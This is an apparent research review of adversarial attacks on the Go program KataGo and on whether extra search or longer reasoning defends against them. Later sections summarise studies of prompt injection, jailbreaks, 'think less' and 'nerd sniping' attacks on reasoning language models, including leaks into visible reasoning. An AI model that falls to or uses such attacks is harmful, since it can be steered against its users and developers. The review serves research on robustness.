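In one of these games, the adversary claimed the centre at move 17 and had finished its inner group by move 49. The program surrounded that group, completing the ring at move 248, while the adversary closed in from outside. The program captured the inner group at move 255, but the adversary played back into the space and built another. By move 283 the ring could no longer be saved, and the adversary captured it at move 335. Pelrine also used a ring to beat the program at 65,536 visits, again by giving his surrounding groups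 plenty of liberties.

The experiment shows that a network without convolutions can have the same weakness. *Vision transformer* concludes that this rules out convolution as the root cause, but a weakness can have several causes, and convolution might still make rings harder to learn. The program was also small and lightly trained compared with KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would judge rings correctly.

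### A hybrid network trained on human games

Some evidence suggests that the design matters. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Wu (not KataGo's creator) and colleagues combined the two designs in one network, expecting the convolutional blocks to pick up local patterns and the transformer blocks to connect distant parts of the board.

For full-size Go, they compared two ten-block networks: one entirely convolutional, and a hybrid with transformer blocks in three of the ten places. To save computation, they trained both on a million games between strong human players on the Tygem server, without self-play. The hybrid played better, winning 60.9% of its games against four early KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional network.

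Both networks then played the original cyclic adversary. Each game began from one of 24 openings taken from the adversary's games against KataGo, all with a ring already on the board. Over 720 games per network, the attack succeeded 70.44% of the time against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the hybrid. The hybrid also predicted the outcome of ladders correctly in 80% of cases, compared with 59% for the convolutional network.

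The hybrid's predictions about rings were still poor. Ju and colleagues trained both networks to predict who would own each point at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. On rings, the mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid. If that is an average over the stones of the ring, predicting 0 ("undecided") for every stone would give an error of 1. On this reading, the convolutional network confidently predicted the wrong owner, while the hybrid was on average no better than a constant prediction of 0.

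The 23.91% figure probably also understates the hybrid's vulnerability, because the adversary had trained only against KataGo. KataGo's defended networks also resisted this adversary until it trained against them, and nobody appears to have published an attack trained against the hybrid.

| Program | Network | Learned from | Test | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Convolutional | Self-play | Full games, adversary trained against KataGo | 97% |
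| Tseng and colleagues' program | Transformer | Self-play | Full games, adversary tuned against this program | 78% |
| Ju and colleagues' baseline | Convolutional | Human games | Ring already on the board, adversary not tuned | 70% |
| Ju and colleagues' hybrid | Mixed | Human games | Ring already on the board, adversary not tuned | 24% |

The two studies used different tests, so the percentages can be compared only within the same study. Convolution can't be the whole explanation, because the pure transformer was also vulnerable to rings. The network's design still matters, because the hybrid did much better than a convolutional network trained on the same games.

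Ju and colleagues' baseline is also evidence against blaming self-play alone, because it had never trained by self-play and still misjudged rings on the board. Large, endangered rings hardly ever occur in either human games or self-play. Wu says a notable case comes up in top professional play only once every few years and usually makes the Go news. This scarcity was half of his original explanation, and neither experiment counts against that half. A transformer could also learn a shortcut that works for nearly every group except a large ring, even if it isn't the shortcut he described.

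KataGo's own transformer networks, released in the summer of 2026, would be a stronger test than a program trained for 563 GPU-days. But if they were trained on the same games as KataGo's other recent networks, their training also included rings, and an attack on them would test the new design and the adversarial training together.

### The case against self-play

Tseng and colleagues argue that self-play is the likeliest remaining cause. A program that trains only against itself always faces an opponent of the same strength that chooses moves the same way. This may reduce exploration, so the program settles into a local equilibrium where its method of judging groups works against a copy of itself but fails badly on rings.

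Shared misjudgements could make this worse. If both copies of the program wrongly evaluate a ring as safe, the side that could attack it will play elsewhere. Because the ring then survives, training on the game slightly reinforces the error. An opponent that evaluated rings differently would have attacked and exposed the error.

Tseng and colleagues reached their conclusion by elimination, which works only if they considered every possible cause. They also name another possibility, that the weakness comes from deep learning more generally, and the result from Ju and colleagues makes this harder to dismiss. A direct test would be to train two programs with the same network and compute, one by self-play and one by another method, and then attack both with equal effort. Nobody appears to have published such a test in Go.

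KataGo's adversarial training provides some indirect evidence. The network learned a good deal from self-play games that started with a ring on the board, so the two copies must have been able to punish at least some of each other's mistakes in such positions. This suggests that the main obstacle was poor exploration (self-play almost never reached such positions without help) rather than shared misjudgement.

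Self-play and the network's design may also make each other worse. In the same online discussion as Wu, another commenter imagined a network that cannot learn the general idea of a ring. When an attacker builds rings in the top left corner, the network learns to be careful there. When the attacker moves to the top right, the network learns to be careful there but forgets what it learned about the top left, and the cycle continues forever.

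Tseng and colleagues later ran nine rounds of attack and defence, and the results fit half of this prediction. The victims learned each variation of the ring more or less separately, but they didn't forget the old ones. Remembering past attacks therefore wasn't enough for them to learn the general idea behind the variations.

### What the alternatives have shown

Several training methods might do better than plain self-play, but the evidence for most of them comes from games very different from Go or doesn't measure how badly an attacker could beat the trained policy.

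The best measurements of exploitability come from poker, where programs using *counterfactual regret minimisation* have beaten professional players. The method tracks how much better each alternative choice would have done, called its regret, and gradually shifts towards the choices with the highest regret. Researchers can compute its exploitability exactly in small poker games, but Wang and colleagues note that the method has difficulty with games that have very many possible situations.

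DeepNash (Perolat and colleagues, 2022) shows that a method aimed at equilibrium can run on a very large game. It plays Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces and whose game tree is $10^{175}$ times larger than Go's. The method builds on the same group's earlier work, which adjusts learning so that two competing policies settle towards an equilibrium instead of circling it. The teams of Wang and Tseng both cite DeepNash as promising, but neither attacked it or tried the method in Go.

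Its size also makes its worst case hard to check. As in Go, researchers can only train attackers and see how well they do. A network that approximates an equilibrium still learns from the positions that come up in training, so if large rings almost never came up, it could presumably misjudge them too.

Population methods address the problem of exploration more directly, by training the learner against many different opponents. Wang and colleagues list three candidates for Go: policy-space response oracles, AlphaStar's league, and the population-based training that Czempin and Gleave proposed in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022). They say these methods may be more robust than self-play but would take more computation. Tseng and colleagues repeated the suggestion a year later, but neither group tested it in Go.

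The paper's own nine-round defence is probably the closest thing to a test of training against a population of opponents, since its growing series of adversaries served as a small population. The final victim still lost to new attackers, which suggests that a handful of similar opponents is not enough. All nine adversaries used rings, so a more varied population might have worked better.

#### Adversaries that must play sensibly

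A newer method, *rational policy gradient*, addresses a different problem: how to use adversaries to train policies for cooperative games (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025, *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*). An ordinary adversary is useless in these games because it can always hurt its partner by sabotaging the game for both of them. In the paper's small example, the adversary has an option that takes a point from the victim whatever the victim does. The adversary always chooses this option, so the victim learns nothing.

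Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the adversary to be *rational*, meaning that its policy must be the best response to at least one policy its partner might play. In the example, this excludes the destructive option. The victim then learns to mix its own two options evenly, which guarantees it half a point on average against any rational partner. In practice, they enforce the rule by training each adversary to do as well as it can with a helper network called a manipulator, which plays so that the adversary learns habits that expose the victim's flaws.

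The paper reports better results than existing methods in several cooperative games, but the method adds nothing for Go. In a zero-sum game, an adversary that minimises the victim's score also maximises its own, so it is already a best response to the victim. Lauffer and colleagues point out that their version of adversarial training then becomes identical to the ordinary one. They also assume in their introduction that self-play in zero-sum games naturally leads to robustness, an assumption the KataGo results had already undermined.

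#### Taking moves away

*When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) does compare self-play with an alternative under attack, but the attack is unusual. Trained attackers delete some of the victim's legal moves before it chooses. The tests covered small poker games and two grid games. In the largest poker game, which had 5,531 situations for the victim to learn, the victim lost an average of 3.00 a hand under attack, compared with 0.63 when moves disappeared at random and 0.09 when none did.

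An opponent in Go cannot remove a player's good moves, and even a perfect player would lose without them, so the losses do not measure exploitability in the usual sense.

Kujur reports that self-play amplifies the damage. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the victim scored −0.841 against a frozen opponent and −0.975 against one that kept learning. Similar victims scored about −0.02 without any attack, so most of the loss occurred even against the frozen opponent. The comparison measures how much more a victim loses when its opponent can adapt to the missing moves. It can't show whether self-play created the weakness, because the frozen opponent was a snapshot from the same self-play training.

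Another of Kujur's results is more relevant to alternatives to self-play. One victim used a neural version of fictitious play, which learns an average of its past strategies. In a poker game with ten cards, its score fell from −0.13 to −1.89 under attack. A victim trained with a standard method that does no averaging fell from −0.15 to −2.74. Kujur emphasises that both collapsed, and that averaging cannot bring back a move that no longer exists. Still, the victim that averaged lost about a third less, which is weak evidence in favour of averaging, though the game is far simpler than Go.

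## 2022 to 2024: How much defence extra search bought in Go

Adversarial training and new designs both aim to improve the program's network. Another defence keeps the same network but lets the program search longer before each move. People often misjudge an unfamiliar position at first glance, then correct themselves by working through the moves. If search let a program do the same, it would offer some protection even in positions that training never covered, and defenders would not need to know about the attack in advance.

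Unlimited search would certainly work as a defence because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a program that could evaluate every possible move perfectly would never make a mistake. No computer can do that in Go, so the value of extra search depends on how quickly a program's mistakes disappear as it searches more.

### Inference-compute robustness

*Inference compute* is the computation a system uses when it acts rather than when it trains. In Go most of it goes into search, so visits per move are a convenient measure. Tseng and colleagues define a policy's *inference-compute robustness* against an adversary as how fast the policy's win rate rises with inference compute. Their overall figure is the slowest rise against any adversary the threat model allows, so it is low if even one adversary keeps winning however much the policy searches.

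The baseline for judging how quickly a policy improves with more search is its win rate against a copy of itself. One copy plays with a fixed number of visits while the other gets more and more. The second copy wins half the games when visits are equal, and its win rate climbs as its budget grows. If the policy's win rate against an adversary climbs much more slowly than this, the policy lacks inference-compute robustness. The baseline also sets an upper limit on the overall figure, provided that the fixed-visit copy counts as one of the allowed opponents.

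Tseng and colleagues present this as the most speculative of their three definitions. A program that beats an adversary every time without search has no room to improve, so its curve is as flat as that of a program that always loses. The slope is therefore informative only alongside the win rates.

### Win rates at up to ten million visits

The original cyclic adversary beat the undefended KataGo network in 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 visits per move, 82% at one million visits and 72% at ten million. Wang and colleagues played only 50 games at each of the two higher settings, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, about 69% to 91% at one million visits and 58% to 84% at ten million. The difference between 82% and 72% could easily be chance, but the drop from 97.3% is too large for that, as is the adversary's majority of wins at ten million visits.

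Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. In a 300-move game, KataGo would need more than six days for its 150 moves. ELF OpenGo used about a hundredth as much search in its matches against professionals.

Wang and colleagues ran the ten-million-visit search on 1,024 parallel threads to finish the games in a reasonable time. Parallel threads tend to make a program weaker for a given number of visits, so the 72% may overstate the adversary's success against a search of the same size run on fewer threads.

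However, the adversary predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo played without search, and these predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. The team's Go expert examined 50 games against KataGo at a million visits. The adversary lost nine, and in five of those it had reached a winning position but then let the ring escape. The team returned to the last winning position in each of these five games and let the adversary simulate some of KataGo's search. It found the winning move in two positions with 10 simulated visits, and in all five with 100,000. If it had gone on to win those games, its total would have risen from 41 wins to 46, or 92%. Part of the protection that search seemed to give KataGo therefore came from the adversary's poor predictions, and an attacker that predicted KataGo's replies better could remove some of it.

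The adversarially trained networks lost less often at high visit counts, but still lost many games. The last column of the table gives each change in Elo points, which the next part explains.

| KataGo network | Attack | Adversary's win rate with less search | Adversary's win rate with more search | KataGo's Elo gain per doubling of visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | Original ring | 97.3% at 4,096 | 82% at 1 million | 45 |
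| June 2022, undefended | Original ring | 82% at 1 million | 72% at 10 million | 30 |
| May 2023 | Original adversary, retrained | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 | 54 |
| December 2023 | Ring with a fixed inner shape | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 70 |
| May 2024 | Large ring | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 37 |
| After nine rounds of defence | Last adversary of the series | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 30 |
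| After nine rounds of defence | Atari | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 270 |
| After nine rounds of defence | Ring after several opening passes | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | 300 |

The 17.5% is 7 wins in 40 games, so the true rate could be from about 7% to 33%. The gift attack is missing because Tseng and colleagues give its results at high visit counts only as a curve, which falls very sharply beyond 1,024 visits.

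### How much each doubling of search is worth

Percentages are awkward for comparing these results, because a win rate has little room to move near 0% or 100%. The Elo scale spreads out the ends. An opponent who wins a fraction $p$ of the games is ahead by

$$d = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

points. For example, the large-ring adversary won 75% of games at 4,096 visits, which puts it 191 points ahead of KataGo. At 65,536 visits it won 56% and was 42 points ahead. Going from 4,096 to 65,536 takes four doublings, so KataGo gained 149 points in four doublings, or about 37 per doubling. These figures describe only the contest between one adversary and one victim. They do not say how either would do against anyone else.

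By this measure, each doubling of search gained the defender roughly 30 to 70 points against the ring attacks that still worked at high visits. The older attack on AlphaZero gives a similar figure, about 28 points per doubling between no search and 800 visits.

Search helps far more against ordinary opponents. Wang and colleagues estimated that the undefended network gained about 1,437 points between 8 and 512 visits, or 240 per doubling. For an older KataGo network, they extrapolated a gain of 834 points between 1,600 and 80,000 visits, or about 148 per doubling. Tseng and colleagues' transformer program gained 111 points when its search doubled from 32,768 to 65,536 visits. So 150 points per doubling is a reasonable round figure for the yardstick, though it comes from ratings in ordinary play, not the exact match that the definition describes.

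At 150 points per doubling of visits, the May 2024 network would have gained 600 points between 4,096 and 65,536 visits, and the large-ring adversary's win rate would have fallen from 75% to about 9%. It actually fell to 56%. The curves that Tseng and colleagues plotted also show that no defended program improved as fast against the strongest adversaries as it did against a copy of itself. The same programs did fairly well by this standard against the gift and atari adversaries.

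#### The search needed to lose only one game in a hundred

To lose only 1% of its games to the large-ring adversary, the May 2024 network would need to be 798 points ahead. It was 42 points behind at 65,536 visits, so it would have to gain 840. At 37 points per doubling of visits, this takes about 22.6 more doublings, or roughly $4 \times 10^{11}$ visits per move. If ten million visits take an hour, one move would take more than four and a half years. At the yardstick's 150 points per doubling, about three million visits would be enough, or about 20 minutes per move.

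The calculation assumes that each doubling of visits adds the same number of points, even far beyond what anyone has tested. The result is also very sensitive to that number. It falls to about 270 million visits at 70 points per doubling and rises to about $2 \times 10^{13}$ at 30. Even the lower figure is 27 times the ten million visits that already took an hour.

The defended networks started from a lower adversary win rate than the undefended one, but extra search didn't help them much more than it helped the undefended network. They gained 30 to 70 points per doubling of search, which overlaps with the undefended network's 30 to 45. Adversarial training seems mainly to have lowered the adversary's win rate without making it fall much faster as search increased, although each figure comes from a different adversary.

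### Why the search does not reach the capture

KataGo's search decides where to spend its visits by the rule that the adversary's search adapted. At a position where KataGo is to move, the next walk down the tree follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\hat\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

The first term is the average value the search has found so far beneath the move. The second term favours moves that the network rates as probable, through $\hat\pi(c)$, and that the search has rarely tried, through $S(c)$. On the opponent's turns, the search subtracts the second term and picks the move with the lowest total, because a good move for the opponent has a low value for KataGo.

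If KataGo's ring is in danger but the network evaluates every continuation as a 99% win, the first term is the same for all moves, and the second term alone determines which move the search tries next. Each time the search tries a move, $S(c)$ grows and the move's second term shrinks, until another move's term is larger. This keeps $\hat\pi(c)/(1+S(c))$ roughly equal across the moves, so each move receives visits in proportion to its probability. A move to which the network gives a probability of 5% gets about 5% of the visits.

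Suppose the adversary needs five such moves in a row to capture the ring. A walk follows all five with probability $0.05^5$, or about one in 3.2 million. The table gives the same calculation for shorter and longer traps.

| Adversary moves needed, each rated at 5% | Visits before one is likely to arrive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 400 |
| 3 | 8,000 |
| 4 | 160,000 |
| 5 | 3.2 million |
| 6 | 64 million |
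| 7 | 1.3 billion |

Each move an attacker can add to the trap multiplies the search the defender needs by 20, which cancels a little over four doublings of the defender's search.

In some ways, these figures understate how much search KataGo needs. They are based on the assumption that the search always picks the right moves for KataGo in between. They also leave out a rule by which KataGo's search marks down moves it has not yet tried, which delays unlikely moves even longer. Reaching the line once is also not enough to change KataGo's choice, because the bad result is averaged with thousands of good ones. The search has to return to the line often enough to lower the average, and then find a move that saves the ring.

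The same formula works much better in ordinary positions because the network's values guide it. If a line is bad for KataGo, the network usually gives a lower value after the first or second move. That lowers $\bar V$, and since the search looks for the opponent's best replies, it soon sends more visits down that line. In a ring attack, the values stay high until the capture is very near, so the search has to get almost to the end of the line by following the network's probabilities alone.

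#### Confidence that gives no warning

A program could also save its longest searches for difficult positions, as people do, but it would need some way to recognize them. During a ring attack, KataGo predicts a near-certain win, so its prediction doesn't indicate that the position is difficult. Wang and colleagues measured the average error of KataGo's predictions at 4,096 visits and found that, in games the adversary won, the error was high for most of the game and approached the normal level only 40 to 50 moves before the end.

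In one game, KataGo's estimate swung wildly between moves 248 and 272, during a fight over repeated captures, before settling on a loss. A rule that added search whenever the estimate became unstable might react to such swings, but in many games the estimate first changes one move before the capture, which is too late. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident.

A rule that gave KataGo more search time in close games would make it more vulnerable, because the rule would reduce search when KataGo wrongly evaluates its position as won. KataGo's normal self-play training already includes a similar feature, which reduces search when one side is clearly winning.

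### Attacks that search does repair

If the problem is that the capture is too many moves ahead, a little search should defeat attacks that take effect soon. The passing trick is the clearest case, because the adversary wins with its next move. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, KataGo lost every game without search but only 15% of games with 8 visits.

Some of that improvement came from the adversary's crude predictions of KataGo's moves. When the adversary simulated KataGo's full search, it still won 88% of games against KataGo at 8 visits, but only 8% at 16 visits. Letting the adversary search more without improving its predictions did not help.

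Even opponents that follow a fixed rule can exploit KataGo when it doesn't search. One such opponent, which played random legal moves as close to the edge as possible, won 45% of its games as White against the undefended network. None of the simple rules tested worked well once KataGo used at least 4 visits.

The gift attack also works quickly, since the adversary's dead group comes back to life a few moves after KataGo gives away its two stones. Tseng and colleagues explain why more search makes the attack harder to set up. KataGo must search that part of the board enough to choose the gift, but not enough to see the group revive. If there are valuable moves elsewhere, KataGo will probably play one of those instead. If there are none, the adversary has no better move than taking the gift, so KataGo's search is likely to follow that line and find the revival. The adversary therefore has to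 balance how KataGo's search is divided across the whole board, and the margin for error shrinks as the search grows.

A ring attack has no such conflict. The attacker does better the less KataGo searches near the ring, and the decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture.

The atari attack also captures a ring, but does so on the move after KataGo's fatal mistake, so it helps separate the effect of the trap's length from that of the group's shape. The adversary's win rate fell from 81% when KataGo used 512 visits to 4% at 4,096, and it could not win at 8,192. The last adversary of the nine-round series attacked the same network with a different kind of ring and won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Both adversaries had trained against that network when it used at most 512 visits, so the amount of search they faced in training doesn't explain the difference.

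The original adversary's development during training supports the same conclusion. To beat a victim searching with 4,096 visits, it seemed to need at least three moves between the victim's last chance to save the group and the group's capture.

The adversary that opens with several passes fits this pattern less easily. It uses a fairly conventional ring, yet its win rate fell from 91% to 5%, which surprised Tseng and colleagues. Perhaps its traps also close quickly, but the win rates alone can't show this. The team suggests that training is sensitive to its starting point and to chance, so it may produce an adversary with a fragile strategy even when stronger ones exist.

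### The same positions with more search

Win rates do not fully show whether more search improves a program's judgement. A program that searches more may also win more often because it builds fewer rings for unrelated reasons, or because it plays differently from the victim the adversary trained against. To remove these effects, Wang and colleagues took positions from games that KataGo had already lost and had it choose a move again with more search.

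The team used games in which KataGo, searching with 1,600 visits, played an older version of the cyclic adversary that had trained against at most 256 visits. The expert chose ten positions where KataGo had its last chance to win and where right and wrong moves were fairly clear. The team also tested six positions from similar games in which the capture came only three moves after the last chance.

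| Visits | Winning move found, ten chosen positions | Winning move found, six three-move traps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

KataGo solved the remaining three-move trap with 2.5 million visits, but not with one million. The extra search therefore improved its judgement in the same positions, rather than only making its moves harder for the adversary to predict.

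The three-move traps also show that the network's poor judgement, as well as the distance to the capture, increases the search needed. Players alternate, so about two of the three moves belong to the adversary. If the network gave each of them a 5% probability, the search should reach the capture after about 400 visits, yet most of these positions needed between 50,000 and 500,000. One possible explanation is that the network gave each move only about 0.2%, which would delay the first arrival until about 250,000 visits. Another is that the search reaches the capture early but takes much longer to find KataGo's saving move.

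The transformer program provides a milder example. Tseng and colleagues built a ring position on an 11-by-11 board that Black should win. With 512 visits, the program's estimate of White's chance of winning averaged 79.9%. When they swapped one stone and broke the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the estimate for the unbroken ring was only 6.5%, correctly favouring Black.

Positions from the fully trained adversary's games were much harder. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games in which it had beaten KataGo at a million visits, and let KataGo search each one with a billion visits, about a hundred times the search typical of tournaments between computers. KataGo chose a losing move in all five. The team tested only five positions, all from games KataGo had lost, so the result can't show how often such positions arise. It does show that in some of them KataGo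 still chooses a losing move with far more search than is practical.

#### Longer traps against longer searches

The adversary also adapted to opponents that searched more. The expert compared 25 wins by the older adversary against KataGo at 1,600 visits with 25 wins by the fully trained adversary against KataGo at ten million visits. On average, the capture came 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it in the first group and 8.4 moves after in the second. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The positions in the second group were also more complex, with more plausible moves to consider.

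This comparison changed both the adversary and KataGo's search, so it can't show how much of the increase came from training. Shorter traps may have stopped working at ten million visits and dropped out of the sample of wins. Both explanations are consistent with search stopping shorter traps from working before longer ones.

People can deliberately lengthen a trap. In Pelrine's win with the fixed-shape ring, his decisive move also threatened something else, and KataGo would have misplayed the critical position even with 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues expect that a person could overcome even more search by making a second threat that KataGo can't answer without losing the ring, and by delaying that loss by many moves.

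#### Search after adversarial training

Search helps more when the network assigns a higher probability to the moves that make up a trap. In the earlier example of a trap that needs five moves, if adversarial training raised the network's probability for each move from 5% to 20%, the chance that a walk follows all five would rise from one in 3.2 million to one in 3,125. An ordinary search of 4,096 visits would then probably reach the end of the trap. Without that training, the same improvement would take about a thousand times as much search.

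Similarly, when KataGo's developers trained it against the original attack, this removed most of the mistakes that the attack exploited, and search removed the rest. The original adversary had won every game against the undefended network without search. Against the May 2023 network, Wang and colleagues found that it won 5.9% of 2,000 games without search and none of 400 when KataGo used 1,600 visits.

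But this protection did not extend to the retrained adversary, which placed its ring in a different part of the board.

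## 2025 to 2026: Does longer reasoning protect language models?

Extra search protected KataGo well against traps that closed within a few moves, but much less well against longer ones. Researchers can run a similar experiment on language models, which are a very different kind of policy. A language model is a neural network that extends a text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Reasoning models*, such as OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini from 2024, write out intermediate steps before they answer.

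The network's weights stay the same whether it writes a hundred tokens of reasoning or ten thousand. Researchers can therefore keep the model and the attack fixed, vary the number of reasoning tokens as they would vary the number of visits in a tree search, and record how often the attack works.

### Where the comparison with Go breaks down

KataGo's search applies the rules of Go exactly, so if it follows a sequence of moves far enough, the capture appears on the simulated board whatever the network predicted. A language model has no such simulator. The same network that processed the input incorrectly also generates the reasoning about it, so longer reasoning may repeat the error instead of exposing it.

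The outcome of an attack on a language model is also often harder to judge. A Go program either wins or loses, but two reviewers may disagree about whether a model's answer breaks the developer's rules. Language models can receive far more possible inputs, too. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, while Go has around $10^{170}$ positions.

An opponent in Go can only place stones or pass, but someone attacking a language model can use written instructions to try to change how the model reasons, or whether it reasons at all. In a *prompt injection*, for example, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read while working for somebody else. In a *jailbreak*, the user words a request to get an answer that the developer's rules forbid.

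### OpenAI's experiments on o1

In January 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues reported tests on o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They made the models reason more by using the same setting that improves their ordinary performance. They did not train the models against the attacks, and they prompted them to watch for trouble only in some image tests.

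The simplest task was a maths problem, either basic arithmetic or a question from a standard test set. The model was told to ignore a marked section of the prompt, where the attacker could write anything. The attacker wanted the model to answer 42, the right answer plus one, or the right answer times seven. These goals are artificial, but they make it clear whether an attack succeeded.

In a second task, the model had to answer a question from a web page that contained both the answer and planted instructions. A third group of tasks tested whether the model followed safety rules, some clear and others open to interpretation. The team varied both the attacker's effort and the model's.

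| Attack | Measure of the attacker's effort | Effect of longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Many examples of the wrong behaviour | Length of the examples | Success fell towards zero on the maths tasks |
| Automated attacker that learns from its failures | Number of attempts, up to 25 | Success fell on the maths tasks, but not on harmful requests |
| Instructions planted in a web page | Number of instructions | Success fell to zero in most settings |
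| Numerical inputs optimised against the model | Number of inputs and optimisation steps | Success fell on nearly all tasks, but enough inputs still worked |
| Altered images | Not varied | Success fell a little |

The many-example attack on maths grew stronger with more examples, but for any fixed number of examples, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer. More computation protected the model even though nobody had trained it on the attack, as people had hoped search would do in Go.

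Attack success did not always fall steadily. When the attacker wanted the model to give the correct answer multiplied by seven, the attack failed at the lowest levels of reasoning, succeeded more often at slightly higher levels, then less often as reasoning increased further. The team thinks that with very little reasoning the model could not follow the attacker's instruction properly. A small increase in reasoning can therefore help the attacker.

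Most of these attackers were weak compared with those in the Go experiments. The many-example attack was the same for every model. The automated attacker adapted, but had at most 25 attempts, while the original ring adversary trained on about a million games. KataGo's defended networks also looked safe before anyone trained an attack against them.

The attack with optimised inputs was the closest match to a trained Go adversary. It replaces some of the words the model reads with vectors of numbers, and adjusts those vectors until the model gives the attacker's answer. This requires the model's weights, which ordinary users of o1 do not have. Longer reasoning still helped the model resist this attack on nearly all tasks. But without limits on the size of the vectors, adding more of them quickly brought the attacker's success rate close to 100%. Size-limited vectors, in large enough numbers,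 were also quite effective at the longest reasoning tested.

#### Human attackers

Zaremba and colleagues also asked 40 people to attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The attackers looked for ways around rules on four kinds of harmful content until they had 20 successful prompts per level. The team then tried each successful prompt at the other four levels.

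| Reasoning level | Success of prompts found at other levels | Average attempts per success | Approximate chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 | 9% |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 | 6% |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 | 6% |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 | 6% |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 | 4% |

The last column is one divided by the average number of attempts. The highest level of reasoning roughly halved the attackers' chances of success, which is useful, but the chances remained far above zero. The middle three levels hardly differ in the number of attempts, and the top three hardly differ on prompts from other levels.

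Longer reasoning helped more consistently in a test with published jailbreaks. The team combined 35 of them with 60 harmful requests and scored the worst tenth of the responses to each request. The score rose almost without interruption as the models reasoned longer.

#### Unclear rules

When the automated attacker could rewrite harmful requests freely, it soon succeeded at every level of reasoning. It often reworded requests to remove any obvious bad intent, and an informative answer to the new wording arguably broke no rule. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the automatic grader and the model's policy, and do not count it as a failure of robustness.

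They compare the developer's policy to a law and the model to a judge. More time can help a judge apply the law correctly if it is clear, but won't fix vague wording. In their account, a response is safe only if the model separates instructions from other text, someone has written adequate rules, the model knows those rules, and it applies them correctly to the case. Their experiments concern only whether the model applies the rules correctly.

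This is a fair account of what they tested, but it narrows the result considerably. An attacker outside the laboratory can choose the unclear cases. Go has no such cases, because its rules make clear whether a ring of stones has been captured.

#### Attacks on the reasoning itself

Two of the exceptions are possible only because the model reasons. In one, which the team calls "think less", the attacker gets the model to shorten its reasoning, which weakens it, and then exploits that weakness. This worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview. Developers can at least watch for unusually short reasoning.

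The other exception is reasoning that runs too long. Zaremba and colleagues found that some chains were much longer than the task needed and appeared stuck in unproductive loops. At every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of chains than in those of median length. The team calls this "nerd sniping" and suggests that an attacker could cause it deliberately.

That comparison shows that reasoning length is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is safe, even though longer reasoning helped on average. It does not prove that the extra length caused the failures, because a confusing input could both lengthen the reasoning and make the attack more likely to work.

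### Smaller models, and reasoning that others can see

OpenAI's models are closed, and the paper gives little detail about how the setting lengthens the reasoning. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, July 2025) repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion weights. It controlled the length of the reasoning directly, using *budget forcing*. If the reasoning reaches a set number of tokens, this method cuts it off and prompts the model for its final answer. If the model ends its reasoning earlier, the method adds the word "Wait" and the model continues.

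The reasoning budgets ran from 100 to 16,000 tokens. At the largest budget, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of injected instructions, up from about 35% at the smallest. It also kept a secret in its prompt about 80% of the time, up from 60%. Longer reasoning made little difference on plainly harmful requests, which Qwen3-8B refused around 70% of the time at every budget.

Like OpenAI, Wu and colleagues found gains where the prompt clearly specified what the model must do, and little or no gain where the model had to judge what counts as harmful. They think the gain against injection came mainly from their prompts, in which they instructed the model not to follow instructions in the data, and that a longer chain of reasoning gave the model more opportunity to apply that rule.

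#### The reversal

All these figures count only the final answer. Wu and colleagues then searched the reasoning for the forbidden content, as an attacker could if the developer displayed it. By this measure, more reasoning made every kind of attack more successful. For injected instructions, the robustness of R1-Qwen-14B fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% with 16,000. For harmful requests, the models' robustness fell by 20 to 40 percentage points.

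Some of this decline follows from the definition. A longer text contains everything in its first part, so it cannot contain fewer slips. Suppose each token carries the same small, independent chance $p$ of a harmful slip. The chance of getting through one token safely is $1-p$, and of getting through $L$ tokens safely is $(1-p)^L$. The total risk is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^L$$

| Chance of a slip per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
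|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 7.7% | 14.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 55.1% | 79.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63.2% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |

As long as the total chance is small, it grows almost in proportion to the number of tokens. Keeping it below 1% over 16,000 tokens would require a chance per token below about one in 1.6 million.

Real slips are not independent. A model that has identified an instruction as hostile is probably less likely to follow it later, and one that has started to follow it is more likely to continue. Some prompts may also carry almost no risk at any length. The formula therefore shows how quickly small risks can add up, but not what a particular model will do.

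Whether the slips matter depends on what the attacker wants. A slip that the model later corrects does no harm if the attacker wants to change the final answer. But an attacker who wants a secret or dangerous instructions succeeds if they appear in the visible reasoning, even in a sentence about why the model must not reveal them.

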